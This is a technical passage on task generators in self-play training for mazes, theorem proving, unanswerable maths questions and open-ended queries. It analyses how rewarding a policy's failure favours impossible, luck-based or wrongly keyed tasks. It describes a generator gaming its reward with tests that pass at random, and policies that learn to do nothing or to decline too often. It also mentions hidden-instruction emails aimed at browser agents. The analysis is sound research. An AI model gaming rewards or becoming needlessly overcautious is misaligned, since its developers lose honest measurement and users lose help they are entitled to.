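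The entry for D depends on who is trying. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be behind either door, and the policy opens the left one with probability $q$. Its chance of success is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $q$ is. Someone who knows the door scores 1. The difference of 0.5 is regret, but no amount of training can reduce it, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) accordingly calls this sort of regret irreducible. The rule of one try matters too. If the agent could go back and open the other door, D would be an ordinary maze that takes a little memory.

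E has a close counterpart in the theorem-proving experiments. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the 3,323 problems that Bailey and colleagues had kept. A different training method, which added generated practice theorems, solved almost 10% of these. Until then, their scores were the same as those of false theorems. Some of the remaining 90% may be false theorems that the checking model missed, and the rest are true but harder.

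Even a solve rate of zero is only an estimate. Bailey and colleagues gave the policy eight attempts at each problem per round. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of rounds, so a problem that looks like C or E in one round may be a very hard B.

Difficult tasks without obvious defects exist, but making them takes work. Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched with 74 tasks, and the best model succeeded 34.4% of the time. Before release, domain experts compared the instructions with the tests, and reviewers ran reference solutions, ordinary agents and agents told to cheat. One model, Fable 5, scored 83.8% on the previous version and 33.8% on this one. A batch of broken tasks would also cause such a drop, and the reviews are the main reason to think that broken tasks didn't cause this one.

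### Questions that have no answer

Whether an unanswerable question is a degenerate task depends on whether the policy is rewarded for recognizing that it can't be answered. For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had a language model, o3-mini, make some of them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something not mentioned in the problem, or remove the question itself.

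In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers have an average of 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has several answers. The numbers could run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52 with 21 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

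Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so a damaged question is the same as maze C, because no reply can score. Shi and colleagues added a line to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a damaged question, that reply earned 1 and anything else earned 0. On an intact question, only the correct answer earned 1. A policy can then earn the maximum score of 1 on a damaged question by noticing that information is missing, so the question is no longer degenerate, even though it still can't be answered.

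The researchers trained four small models on the original problems, then retrained them from the same starting point with 10% of the problems damaged. The table gives the results in percent for both training sets, with the original set first.

| Model | "I don't know" on damaged problems | Accuracy, school problems (GSM8K) | Accuracy, competition problems (AMC23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
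| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

Ordinary training had made the models worse at declining unanswerable problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a separate set of unanswerable problems labelled by people. Ordinary training cut that to 8%, and the mixture raised it to 85%. The smallest model learned almost nothing when 10% of the problems were damaged and needed 30%. A larger share also lowered average accuracy on answerable problems. With half the problems damaged, it fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

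The habit of declining seemed to carry over to factual questions. On a set of unanswerable ones, such as "where are all aliens located?", Qwen2.5-7B went from declining 1% of the time to 94%. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the model recognises unanswerable factual questions or now declines factual questions in general.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the damaged questions by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes to be correct. If a supposedly damaged question still had an answer, the new rule gave 0 for that answer and 1 for "I don't know". The researchers had therefore probably added a few wrongly graded tasks while repairing one kind of degenerate task.

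Later work uses finer rules. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.0 for asking about the missing fact, 0.6 for a formula that leaves it as a variable and 0.3 for declining. An answer that states an invented assumption gets −0.3, and one that hides it gets −1.0. "I don't know", which earned full marks from Shi and colleagues, therefore gets only 0.3. On a benchmark of 274 questions with missing facts, answer-only training lowered one model's score from 22.8 to 8.7, and training with the new scale raised it to 51.7. The benchmark sorts replies into the same categories as the training reward, so part of that gain may reflect a fit to the scale. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards the model for correctly identifying what is missing, since a model can learn to decline without identifying the gap.

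### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a lorry stops across the road 20 metres ahead, with no room to steer around it. Even if the car brakes at once, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs almost 29 metres to stop. If the policy scores 1 for avoiding a collision and 0 otherwise, the task is like maze C, and braking scores no better than accelerating. But a car that brakes hits the lorry at about 11 metres per second, with 30% of its original kinetic energy. If the score instead falls as the force of the impact rises, braking scores better than accelerating, and the task tests a skill.

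*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) describes simulated cars trained in situations that included inevitable crashes. One reward counted the participants in collisions, and another considered how severe the injuries would be. With the learned policies, cars that could brake and steer did better than cars that could only brake in a straight line, in some cases by 60%.

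Some generators of driving scenarios, such as *SaFeR* (2026), exclude inevitable collisions because no policy could solve them. That makes sense if the score only records whether a crash happened, but it would be a poor choice for an emergency-braking system. A regulation published on EUR-Lex requires such systems to brake to avoid a collision or make it less severe, so unavoidable crashes are among the tasks these systems are meant to handle.

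### Traps that somebody might set

A task can look like a trick and still be fair. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes "trap tasks" made by changing one condition of a problem so that the usual method no longer applies. The researchers tested nine language-model set-ups, each on traps whose original version it could solve. The weakest set-up failed 36% of its traps and the strongest failed 3%. A model can avoid these traps by checking whether a formula applies before using it, which environmental scientists have to do all the time.

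Quirks are harder to judge because whether they make a task degenerate depends on the target tasks. An email with hidden instructions to send the user's resignation is highly contrived, and no honest correspondent would write one. It might count as degenerate for a model that only summarises a company's own manuals, but it is a target task for a browser agent that reads messages from strangers, because attackers will send such emails. Similarly, few ordinary opponents would use the ring attack on KataGo, but someone who has studied the program might. Even the dollar sign in the wrong field matters for an agent that fills in payment forms. Bercovich agrees that models should get formatting right, but not that Terminal-Bench should measure it.

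The set of target tasks can also change once people learn about a quirk. If they start testing for it, a weakness that a developer dismissed as a laboratory curiosity may come up in real use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) suggests that researchers catch language models posing as survey participants by altering familiar puzzles. One well-known puzzle tests whether the reader understands that a character can't see inside a container. In the altered version the container is transparent, but the models still gave the usual answer. The paper advises researchers to keep redesigning such checks and not to treat a wrong answer as proof that a participant is a model, because people sometimes fail them too.

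## Why rewarding failure alone produces tasks that do not transfer

Four premises together imply that a generator rewarded for the policy's failure will produce broken tasks, even though the reward does not explicitly favor them.

1. The generator earns $1 - p$ for a task, where $p$ is the policy's solve rate.
2. Degenerate tasks earn the maximum, or close to it.
3. Degenerate tasks are easier to find than tasks that are both hard and fair.
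4. Training pushes a generator towards whatever pays well and is easy to find.

If all four are true, a generator trained for long enough will produce mostly degenerate tasks. Whether the policy learns anything useful from them is a separate question.

### The five mazes under a reward for failure

| Maze | Solve rate $p$ | Generator's reward $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, already mastered | 1 | 0 |
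| B, solved one time in four | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C, goal walled off | 0 | 1 |
| D, two identical doors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E, solvable but never yet solved | 0 | 1 |

B is probably the best of these tasks for practice, because the policy succeeds often enough to learn from it and still has plenty to learn. But B gets a lower reward than C, which nobody can solve. C and E tie for the highest reward, and no reward based only on the solve rate could distinguish them.

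The tie ends once the policy starts learning to solve E. When it solves E half the time, E earns only 0.5, and the generator has to find another maze like it to earn 1 again. C keeps earning 1 however good the policy becomes, so even a generator that initially produced C and E equally often would drift towards C.

The generator's reward for D looks low only because D has two doors. With $N$ identical doors and one try, the solve rate is $1/N$ and the reward is $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.75 for four doors and 0.99 for a hundred.

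### How far each premise holds

Minimax training satisfies the first premise exactly, but many recent systems do not. Zhao and colleagues' program-writing model and Bailey and colleagues' theorem-writing model earn $1 - p$ only on tasks that the policy solves at least once. Under this rule, C and E no longer rank first, but tasks that depend on luck still earn a reward. A maze with four identical doors earns 0.75, the same as B.

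*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* includes a theoretical analysis of how far a clever generator could exploit such a rule. In that system, the bug-injecting agent earns −0.8 if none or all of eight repair attempts succeed, and $1 - 1.8s$ otherwise, where $s$ is the fraction that succeed. If the true solve rate is $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8,$$

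which is highest when $p$ is about a quarter. A generator that can write its own tests can hit this target without posing a real problem, by writing a test that draws a random number and passes a quarter of the time. Suppose the developers then insist on repeatable tests. The test can calculate its random number from the text of the submitted code, so that the same code always gets the same verdict but each new attempt is a new draw. The analysis covers what the reward permits, and the agent in the experiments didn't have to discover any of this for the problem to exist.

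The second premise holds most strongly when the answer key is wrong. A policy that always gives the right answer scores zero against a wrong key, so the generator's reward for such a task rises as the policy improves. Wrong keys are also easy to produce if the generator supplies the answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that there is no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's. Tasks that rely on clutter or model quirks fit the premise less well, since they reward the generator only to the extent that they confuse the policy.

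The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In a grid where the agent moves up, down, left and right, two blocks can seal off a goal in a corner, and the generator can put the remaining blocks anywhere. To build E, the generator must leave a route that this particular policy can't find, and one misplaced block can open a shortcut or close the route.

Searching for difficulty also concentrates existing defects. Suppose that 5 of every 100 theorems are false and that a prover easily proves 90% of the rest. Discarding the easy ones leaves the 5 false theorems alongside 9 or 10 true ones, so the false share rises from 5% to about a third. Bailey and colleagues filtered their theorem collection in a similar way before drawing their sample of 5,000, discarding statements that either of two existing provers solved too often. They also discarded statements whose negation the stronger prover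 could prove, which removes some of the false ones. The search for hard theorems probably helps explain why a third of the sample still looked unprovable.

The premise fails if the task format rules out the defects, as it does for Alice's tasks, at least where Bob has to repeat what she has just done. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Its generator earned exactly $1 - p$ for writing short programs whose output the policy had to predict. With unfiltered Python programs, the policy's accuracy fell from about 0.14 to 0.002 as programs with unpredictable output filled the training pool. With a miniature language of 15 operators, in which any expression that runs has exactly one whole number as its result, the policy ended at 0.50, close to its starting accuracy of 0.53. Ruling out ambiguity prevented the collapse, but rewarding failure still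 produced no clear gain.

How soon the fourth premise takes effect depends on how long the generator trains and how far it can move from its starting behaviour. The minimax generator of Dennis and colleagues started from random weights and built mazes with unreachable goals. A language model starts with a strong tendency to write sensible questions, and developers often add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. To take advantage of this, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* advises developers to base the tasks on large amounts of real code and, unusually for self-play, to stop training well before the generator has worked out its best strategy.

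### Why practice on these tasks does not help

An update on a generated task helps with the target tasks if it moves the network's weights in a direction that improves performance there too. *CompassPlay* (2026), which describes a generator trained on this principle, approximates the benefit of one small update as

$$U \approx \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the gradient from the generated task, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient from a set of reference tasks that stand in for the target tasks. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero if they are at right angles or if $g$ is zero.

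With an impossible task, $g$ is usually zero. Under the group-normalised recipe that Yang and colleagues describe, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task, the advantages depend only on the fraction $p$ of attempts that succeed. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

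| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | (none) | 0 |

In the last row, maze C, the policy makes eight attempts and learns nothing. If nine tenths of the generated mazes are like C, the policy gets a tenth of the useful practice for about the same amount of computation. Maze E also gives a gradient of zero until an attempt succeeds. A reward of $1 - p$ is therefore highest at $p = 0$, where this kind of training provides no gradient, even when the task is fair.

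Failed attempts do affect the policy if trying has a cost. Suppose each attempt at a maze costs 0.05 in time or energy, success earns 1, and staying put earns 0. If the policy solves a quarter of its attempts at fair mazes and a fraction $f$ of the mazes are impossible, an attempt is worth

$$0.25(1-f) - 0.05$$

on average. With no impossible mazes this is 0.20, so the policy should try. When 90% are impossible it is −0.025, and the best policy is to stay put. A policy that can't tell the two kinds apart at the start will carry this habit over to target mazes, where trying would have been worth 0.20. In this case the update opposes the one that the target tasks call for.

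There is little direct evidence that this causes over-caution. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes a theoretical case in which the generator plants a random failure in a codebase and scrambles the code so thoroughly that the software agent can't find it. The agent's best response is then to do nothing. The length penalty used by Bailey and colleagues creates a milder version of the same incentive. A proof attempt that takes up more than 80% of the available text length gets a negative reward, so on a false theorem, where no attempt can succeed, the model can learn only to write less. Bailey and colleagues report no harm from the penalty. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Shi and colleagues, whose models became less accurate on ordinary problems as the share of problems damaged to make them unanswerable grew. But those models were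 rewarded for declining to answer, and a generator of impossible tasks wouldn't offer that reward.

A task decided by luck, by contrast, does produce a gradient. Suppose that four of eight attempts at maze D open the correct door. The successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1, so the update makes that door more likely in future. The next maze may have its goal behind the other door and push the policy back. If the pushes are of equal size, they cancel on average, but any particular run will have some imbalance, typically about 100 pushes in one direction after 10,000 such mazes. A policy can end up always choosing the left door for no good reason, and the same updates disturb weights that it uses for other things.

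Wrong answer keys do more harm than luck because they can train the policy consistently in the wrong direction. The Python result of Pu and colleagues is hard to explain by wasted practice alone, because accuracy should have stayed near 0.14 if the bad programs had merely produced no gradient.

Finally, a policy can learn a real skill that no target task requires. A generator can keep a policy at almost any solve rate by adjusting a single setting, which *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* calls a "tunnel-vision" strategy. For example, it can ask for multiplication with longer and longer numbers, or chain several moderately hard problems together and count the task as solved only if every part is right. If the policy solves each part 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of about 26%. If the policy improves to 95%, the generator can lengthen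 the chain to 27 and keep the solve rate at about 25%. The policy still gets a usable gradient and keeps learning, but the tasks never move beyond one narrow kind of problem.

An experiment in *CompassPlay* suggests that a difficulty reward can add little outside its own domain. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote and solved programming tasks, and the researchers tested it on both programming and mathematics. When the model trained only on solving the tasks, it averaged 55.0% on programming and 48.0% on mathematics. When it also earned reward for writing difficult tasks, it averaged 56.9% and 47.7%. The gain in programming did not carry over to mathematics. The small drop in mathematics is not meaningful, because the first version had only a single run and the second version's mathematics scores varied by about a point between runs.

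### Language Self-Play

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a pure minimax reward for open-ended questions. A single model with 3 billion parameters played both roles. Given a special prompt, it wrote queries as the "Challenger", and without that prompt it answered them as the "Solver". No program can check an answer to an open-ended question, so a reward model, a second network that predicts how good people would find an answer, supplied the scores. The Challenger's advantage for a query $q$ was

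$$A_{\text{Ch}}(q) = \bar{V} - V(q),$$

where $V(q)$ is the average score of the Solver's answers to that query and $\bar{V}$ is the average over all queries in the batch. The worse the answers a query drew, the more the Challenger earned.

The paper's sample queries illustrate where this can lead. After 500 rounds of training, the Challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The Solver's response described the submarine as "highly challenging, if not impossible" but still included a design, which put the water pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the surface pressure instead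 of about 11 times.

In some experiments, the game eventually decayed into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense", despite a KL penalty meant to discourage meaningless queries. With one reward model, the Solver began answering most queries in Python, whether or not code was useful. The grading caused this failure as much as the queries did, because the reward model evidently gave high scores to code that nobody had asked for.

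The remedy was a second score for quality. A copy of the original model read each query and answer and awarded up to seven points, one for each criterion that they met. Two criteria concerned the query (whether the task was identifiable and whether the instruction was clear and specific), and the other five concerned the answer. Both roles received these points on top of their existing reward. The Challenger now earned

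$$-V(q) + V_Q(q),$$

with $V_Q(q)$ as the average quality score, so a query that made no sense was no longer a good way to earn reward. The game also stopped being zero-sum, since both sides could gain from a clear question with a good answer. Kuba and colleagues found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

The measured benefits were smaller than this suggests. The researchers compared each trained model with the original on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, using another language model as the judge. An unchanged model would win a third of the comparisons, tie a third and lose a third. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it, compared with 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions. When the researchers then applied self-play to the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, its win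 rate fell to 40.0% without the quality score but rose to 43.1% with it.

With 805 instructions, each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The drop to 40.0% is too small to show harm, and the rise to 43.1% is at most weak evidence of a benefit. The final experiments also used a different reward model from the one that had led to the Python answers, so they don't measure how well the remedy works against that failure. The results from the original model count against the strongest form of the argument from $1 - p$, because the minimax reward improved performance on instructions that the Challenger had not written. Presumably, training stopped before the queries became bad enough to matter.

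### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues trained their models for much longer and gave no reward for impossible tasks. They wanted to know how many theorems from a fixed set of 3,323 a model could eventually prove if it also practised on theorems it wrote itself. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, has a Solver that writes proofs, a Conjecturer that writes practice theorems and a Guide that grades those theorems. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in Lean proofs. Each round has the following steps.

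1. For each target theorem that the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer reads the theorem and writes a simpler one that might help with it.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target theorem and every practice theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proves in at most half of its attempts.
4. The Conjecturer trains on the product of two scores, $R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$.

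The first score, $R_{\text{solve}}$, is zero if the Solver never proves the practice theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is $1 - p$. A false theorem therefore scores zero, which it would not under a pure reward for failure. Among the remaining theorems, the hardest still score highest.

The Guide compares the practice theorem with its target and gives marks for relevance (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundant premises (0 or 1). These combine as

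$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. A directly useful lemma with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises might score $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$. If its conclusion is a string of three or more largely unrelated alternatives, it scores nothing, however relevant it is.

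The model had a good deal of help in guiding itself, despite what the name suggests. The researchers read the theorems from a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they saw. The original model also followed the required format only 54.7% of the time, so they first trained the Guide on 2,048 examples written by a stronger model. After that, the Guide stayed fixed.

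The researchers tested three versions of plain reinforcement learning on the target theorems and used the best as the baseline. To compare long-run performance, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of theorems each system solved over time and estimated the ceiling from the curve. The full system passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own ceiling was 7% higher. After 6.3 million model outputs, it had solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could solve with four attempts per theorem.

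The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Conjecturer reads an unsolved theorem | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen Conjecturer | yes | no | no | better than the baseline, worse than No Guide |
| No conditioning | no | yes | no | no better than the baseline |

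The No Guide version drifted into clutter, and more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". This coincided with a sharp rise, after about 4 million outputs, in the number of practice theorems the Solver could use. A plausible explanation is that "or" gives the Conjecturer a way to adjust difficulty. A statement of the form "P or Q or R" is true if any one part is true, so adding false alternatives keeps the theorem provable while giving the Solver more ways to go wrong. The Solver had more usable practice theorems than in the full system but proved fewer of the target theorems. The practice theorems had valid proofs and produced gradients, so the zero-gradient calculation can't explain the difference. Evidently, much of what the Solver learned from them didn't help it prove the targets.

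The Conjecturer without conditioning did even worse. Its instructions asked for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics, and it learned to write many that were difficult for the Solver but solvable, yet these brought no improvement over plain reinforcement learning. This version also lacked the Guide, so the fair comparison is with the No Guide version, which had a target theorem to work from. Conditioning on a target helped more than the Guide, which raised the ceiling by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. If the full system's 7% advantage means percentage points, conditioning accounts for roughly 5.4 of them. If it means a relative increase, conditioning accounts for about 2.8 points.

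Even the 1.6-point gap is uncertain. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about any smaller gap. If both ceilings are that uncertain, 1.6 points is only about one standard deviation of the difference. But the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, and that comparison doesn't depend on any fitted curve.

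The frozen Conjecturer never trained, so it could not drift into writing cluttered theorems, yet it did worse than the No Guide version, which drifted badly. The Solver soon learned to prove the kinds of theorem that the frozen Conjecturer tended to write, and it ran short of useful problems to train on. Rewarding difficulty therefore still did some good here, provided that the Conjecturer was given an unsolved theorem and received no reward for writing impossible ones.

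Some evidence suggests that the practice theorems worked as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets the full system solved, the related practice theorems were suitable for training more and more often as the system got closer to solving the target. But a Solver that was getting better at everything would produce the same pattern.

The way the Solver trains can also leave the Conjecturer without useful feedback. In one test, the researchers replaced the Solver's training method with CISPO, which uses group-normalised advantages. The Solver's attempts at a given theorem soon became nearly identical, so it tended to prove a theorem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, and it stopped learning. The system did no better than CISPO without any practice theorems. A better judge of theorem quality wouldn't have fixed this, because the problem came from the Solver.

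A follow-up experiment in *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 theorems and the same starting model, but the generators worked from theorems that the policy had already proved. One generator earned reward for difficulty alone, while the other earned reward for theorems whose gradients resembled those of the original proofs, with a deduction for copying. After 150 rounds, with one run of each, the policy trained on the difficulty-only theorems had solved 2,010 theorems and the other policy had solved 2,031. The second policy had reached 2,010 after only 93 rounds, using 40% less computing time, but its final lead of 21 theorems is small.

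## Regret as the generator's reward

A reward for failure gives mazes C and E the same score because it takes no account of what a better policy could have done there. Regret does. It is the best score that any policy could get on a task, minus the score that the current policy gets:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U^{\theta}(\pi') - U^{\theta}(\pi).$$

On an impossible task, the best possible score is no better than the policy's own, so regret is zero.

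| Maze | Best achievable score | Policy's score | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, solved one time in four | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C, goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D, two identical doors | 1, for someone told the door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E, solvable but never yet solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two rewards differ only on C, which falls from joint first place to joint last under regret, so a generator rewarded for regret gains nothing by walling off the goal.

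Regret does little, however, about the four kinds of defect other than impossibility. D earns the same reward as before. A question with a wrong answer key still earns the maximum, because some policy would give the listed answer and score 1, while a policy that answers correctly scores 0. Tasks that rely on clutter or model quirks also still earn reward, because a good enough policy would cope with them and so the shortfall counts as regret.

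Regret is still a standard choice. *DiscoGen* (2026), which describes a generator of machine learning research tasks, lists it as a theoretically principled objective for environment design, alongside more empirical ones such as learnability.

### Savage's rule and Wald's rule

Dennis and colleagues take the idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed in 1951 to choose the option whose worst-case regret is smallest. Applied to training, this rule, minimax regret, gives the objective

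$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi).$$

Wald's maximin rule uses scores instead, picking the option whose worst score is highest. In a small example from the same paper that distinguishes the two rules, a score of 75 or more counts as a success and a score of 0 or less counts as a failure.

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
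| Policy X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy Y | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No policy can succeed at task 2. Wald's rule still picks X, which scores one point more than Y on that task and a hundred points less on the other, whereas Savage's rule picks Y.

Maximising the average score can also go wrong. Suppose there are five equally likely tasks and six policies. One policy scores 75 on every task. Each of the other five fails a different task, scoring 0 on it and 100 on the rest. Each of these five averages 80, so a developer who maximises the average will choose a policy that fails a solvable task. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, because its worst regret is 25, against 100 for each of the others.

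Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions:

- Every outcome is either a success or a failure.
- Scores within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
- Some single policy succeeds on every task where success is possible.

Minimax regret then selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The policy in the third condition always has a regret smaller than the gap, because its score falls in the same class as the best achievable score. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't minimize worst-case regret.

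Maze D breaks the third condition, since no single policy can always open the correct door.

### PAIRED

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which nobody knows for a maze the generator has just built. PAIRED estimates that score with a second policy, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the protagonist, the policy the developers care about.

1. The generator builds a maze.
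2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return,

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_{\tau^A} U^{\theta}(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\big],$$

   where $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are the attempts of the antagonist and the protagonist.

4. Three updates follow. The protagonist learns to lower the estimate, and the antagonist and the generator both learn to raise it.

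The generator and the antagonist therefore have the same objective. If the generator builds an impossible maze, the antagonist and the protagonist both fail, and the generator gets no reward.

Dennis and colleagues also tried training the two policies on the ordinary maze reward, with only the generator learning from regret. The policies then learned to solve longer mazes, perhaps because regret is a noisy signal for a policy, since it depends partly on how well the other policy does. For the tests on unfamiliar mazes, however, they chose the version that trained all three on regret.

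The maze reward also influences which solvable mazes the generator builds. An agent that reaches the goal after $M$ steps, with a limit of $T$, scores

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T}.$$

With a limit of 250 steps, solving a maze in 10 steps scores 0.964 and solving one in 100 steps scores 0.64. If the antagonist solves both mazes and the protagonist solves neither, the generator earns more for the 10-step maze. It does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, much as Alice did best with the simplest task that Bob couldn't do. Once the protagonist learns the short mazes, the generator has to build longer ones.

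The estimate can differ a good deal from true regret. Suppose that the antagonist is no better than the protagonist and both have a solve rate of $p$. The antagonist succeeds at least once in $n$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so with scores of 0 and 1 the expected estimate is

$$1-(1-p)^n - p.$$

With four attempts, this gives 0.43 for B and 0.44 for D if the policies pick a door at random, and zero for A, C and E. D now ranks slightly above B, even though practice can't improve performance on D. E has the highest true regret but scores the same as the maze with no solution.

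### What the equilibrium result assumes

A second theorem in the PAIRED paper gives conditions under which this three-way game produces a minimax regret policy. The three networks must be in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and the antagonist and the generator must also be unable to gain by changing their behaviour together.

Maze E shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose both policies fail E and the generator never builds it. Building E would not increase the generator's reward, because the antagonist would fail, and learning to solve E would not increase the antagonist's reward, because E never comes up. The protagonist can therefore remain unable to solve E in a stable equilibrium. Without the second requirement, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is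 a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

Neither result shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Three networks trained against one another by gradient updates may never converge, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

### The maze experiments of 2020

The original experiments used a grid with 169 free squares. The generator could place up to 50 blocks, and the agents saw only a five-by-five patch of the grid. For the minimax comparison, the researchers removed the antagonist and rewarded the generator with the negative of the protagonist's mean return. A third set of agents trained on random layouts. All the agents then attempted mazes that no generator had made, including two difficult ones designed by a person.

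| Test maze | Random layouts | Minimax | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Each figure covers five training runs with ten trials each, so 18% is nine successes out of 50. The researchers had also tuned the settings on a different labyrinth and a different maze. The gap in Labyrinth is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are rough.

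As expected, PAIRED's mazes began with few blocks and short routes, then gradually gained more blocks and longer routes during training. The longest mazes that the minimax agents could solve were about as long as those solved by agents trained on random layouts, and training populations of agents and minimax generators did not help.

A second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopper, with a generator that twisted its joints. Over the first 300 rounds, the limit on the generator's strength rose from a tenth of the hopper's strength to its full strength. After that, the minimax generator made the task impossible, and the hopper's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED generator had the same strength available but kept the task feasible, and its hopper performed better when the researchers later changed the robot's mass and the friction. Pinto and colleagues had needed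 to cap the adversary's strength by hand to keep the task feasible.

### When both policies fail

Regret is zero on a task that neither policy can solve, whether the task is impossible or just too hard for both. A generator that starts out producing only such tasks gets no signal about how to change them.

The PAIRED researchers ran into this problem when they tried a generator that went through the grid square by square, deciding what to put in each one. Its agents ended up solving mazes with routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual version. The researchers suspected that an untrained generator of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, so the agents can't start learning and every maze earns the same regret of zero. They advise making sure that a generator acting at random will produce some feasible tasks.

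An antagonist that stops improving causes a similar problem later in training. The protagonist catches up, the estimate falls towards zero, and the generator has nothing left to aim for even if many harder tasks are solvable. One possible remedy is to drop the fixed roles and measure the gap between the best agent in a population and the population's average. With two agents that score $a$ and $b$, this is

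$$\max(a,b) - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{|a-b|}{2},$$

so the generator earns something whenever either agent pulls ahead.

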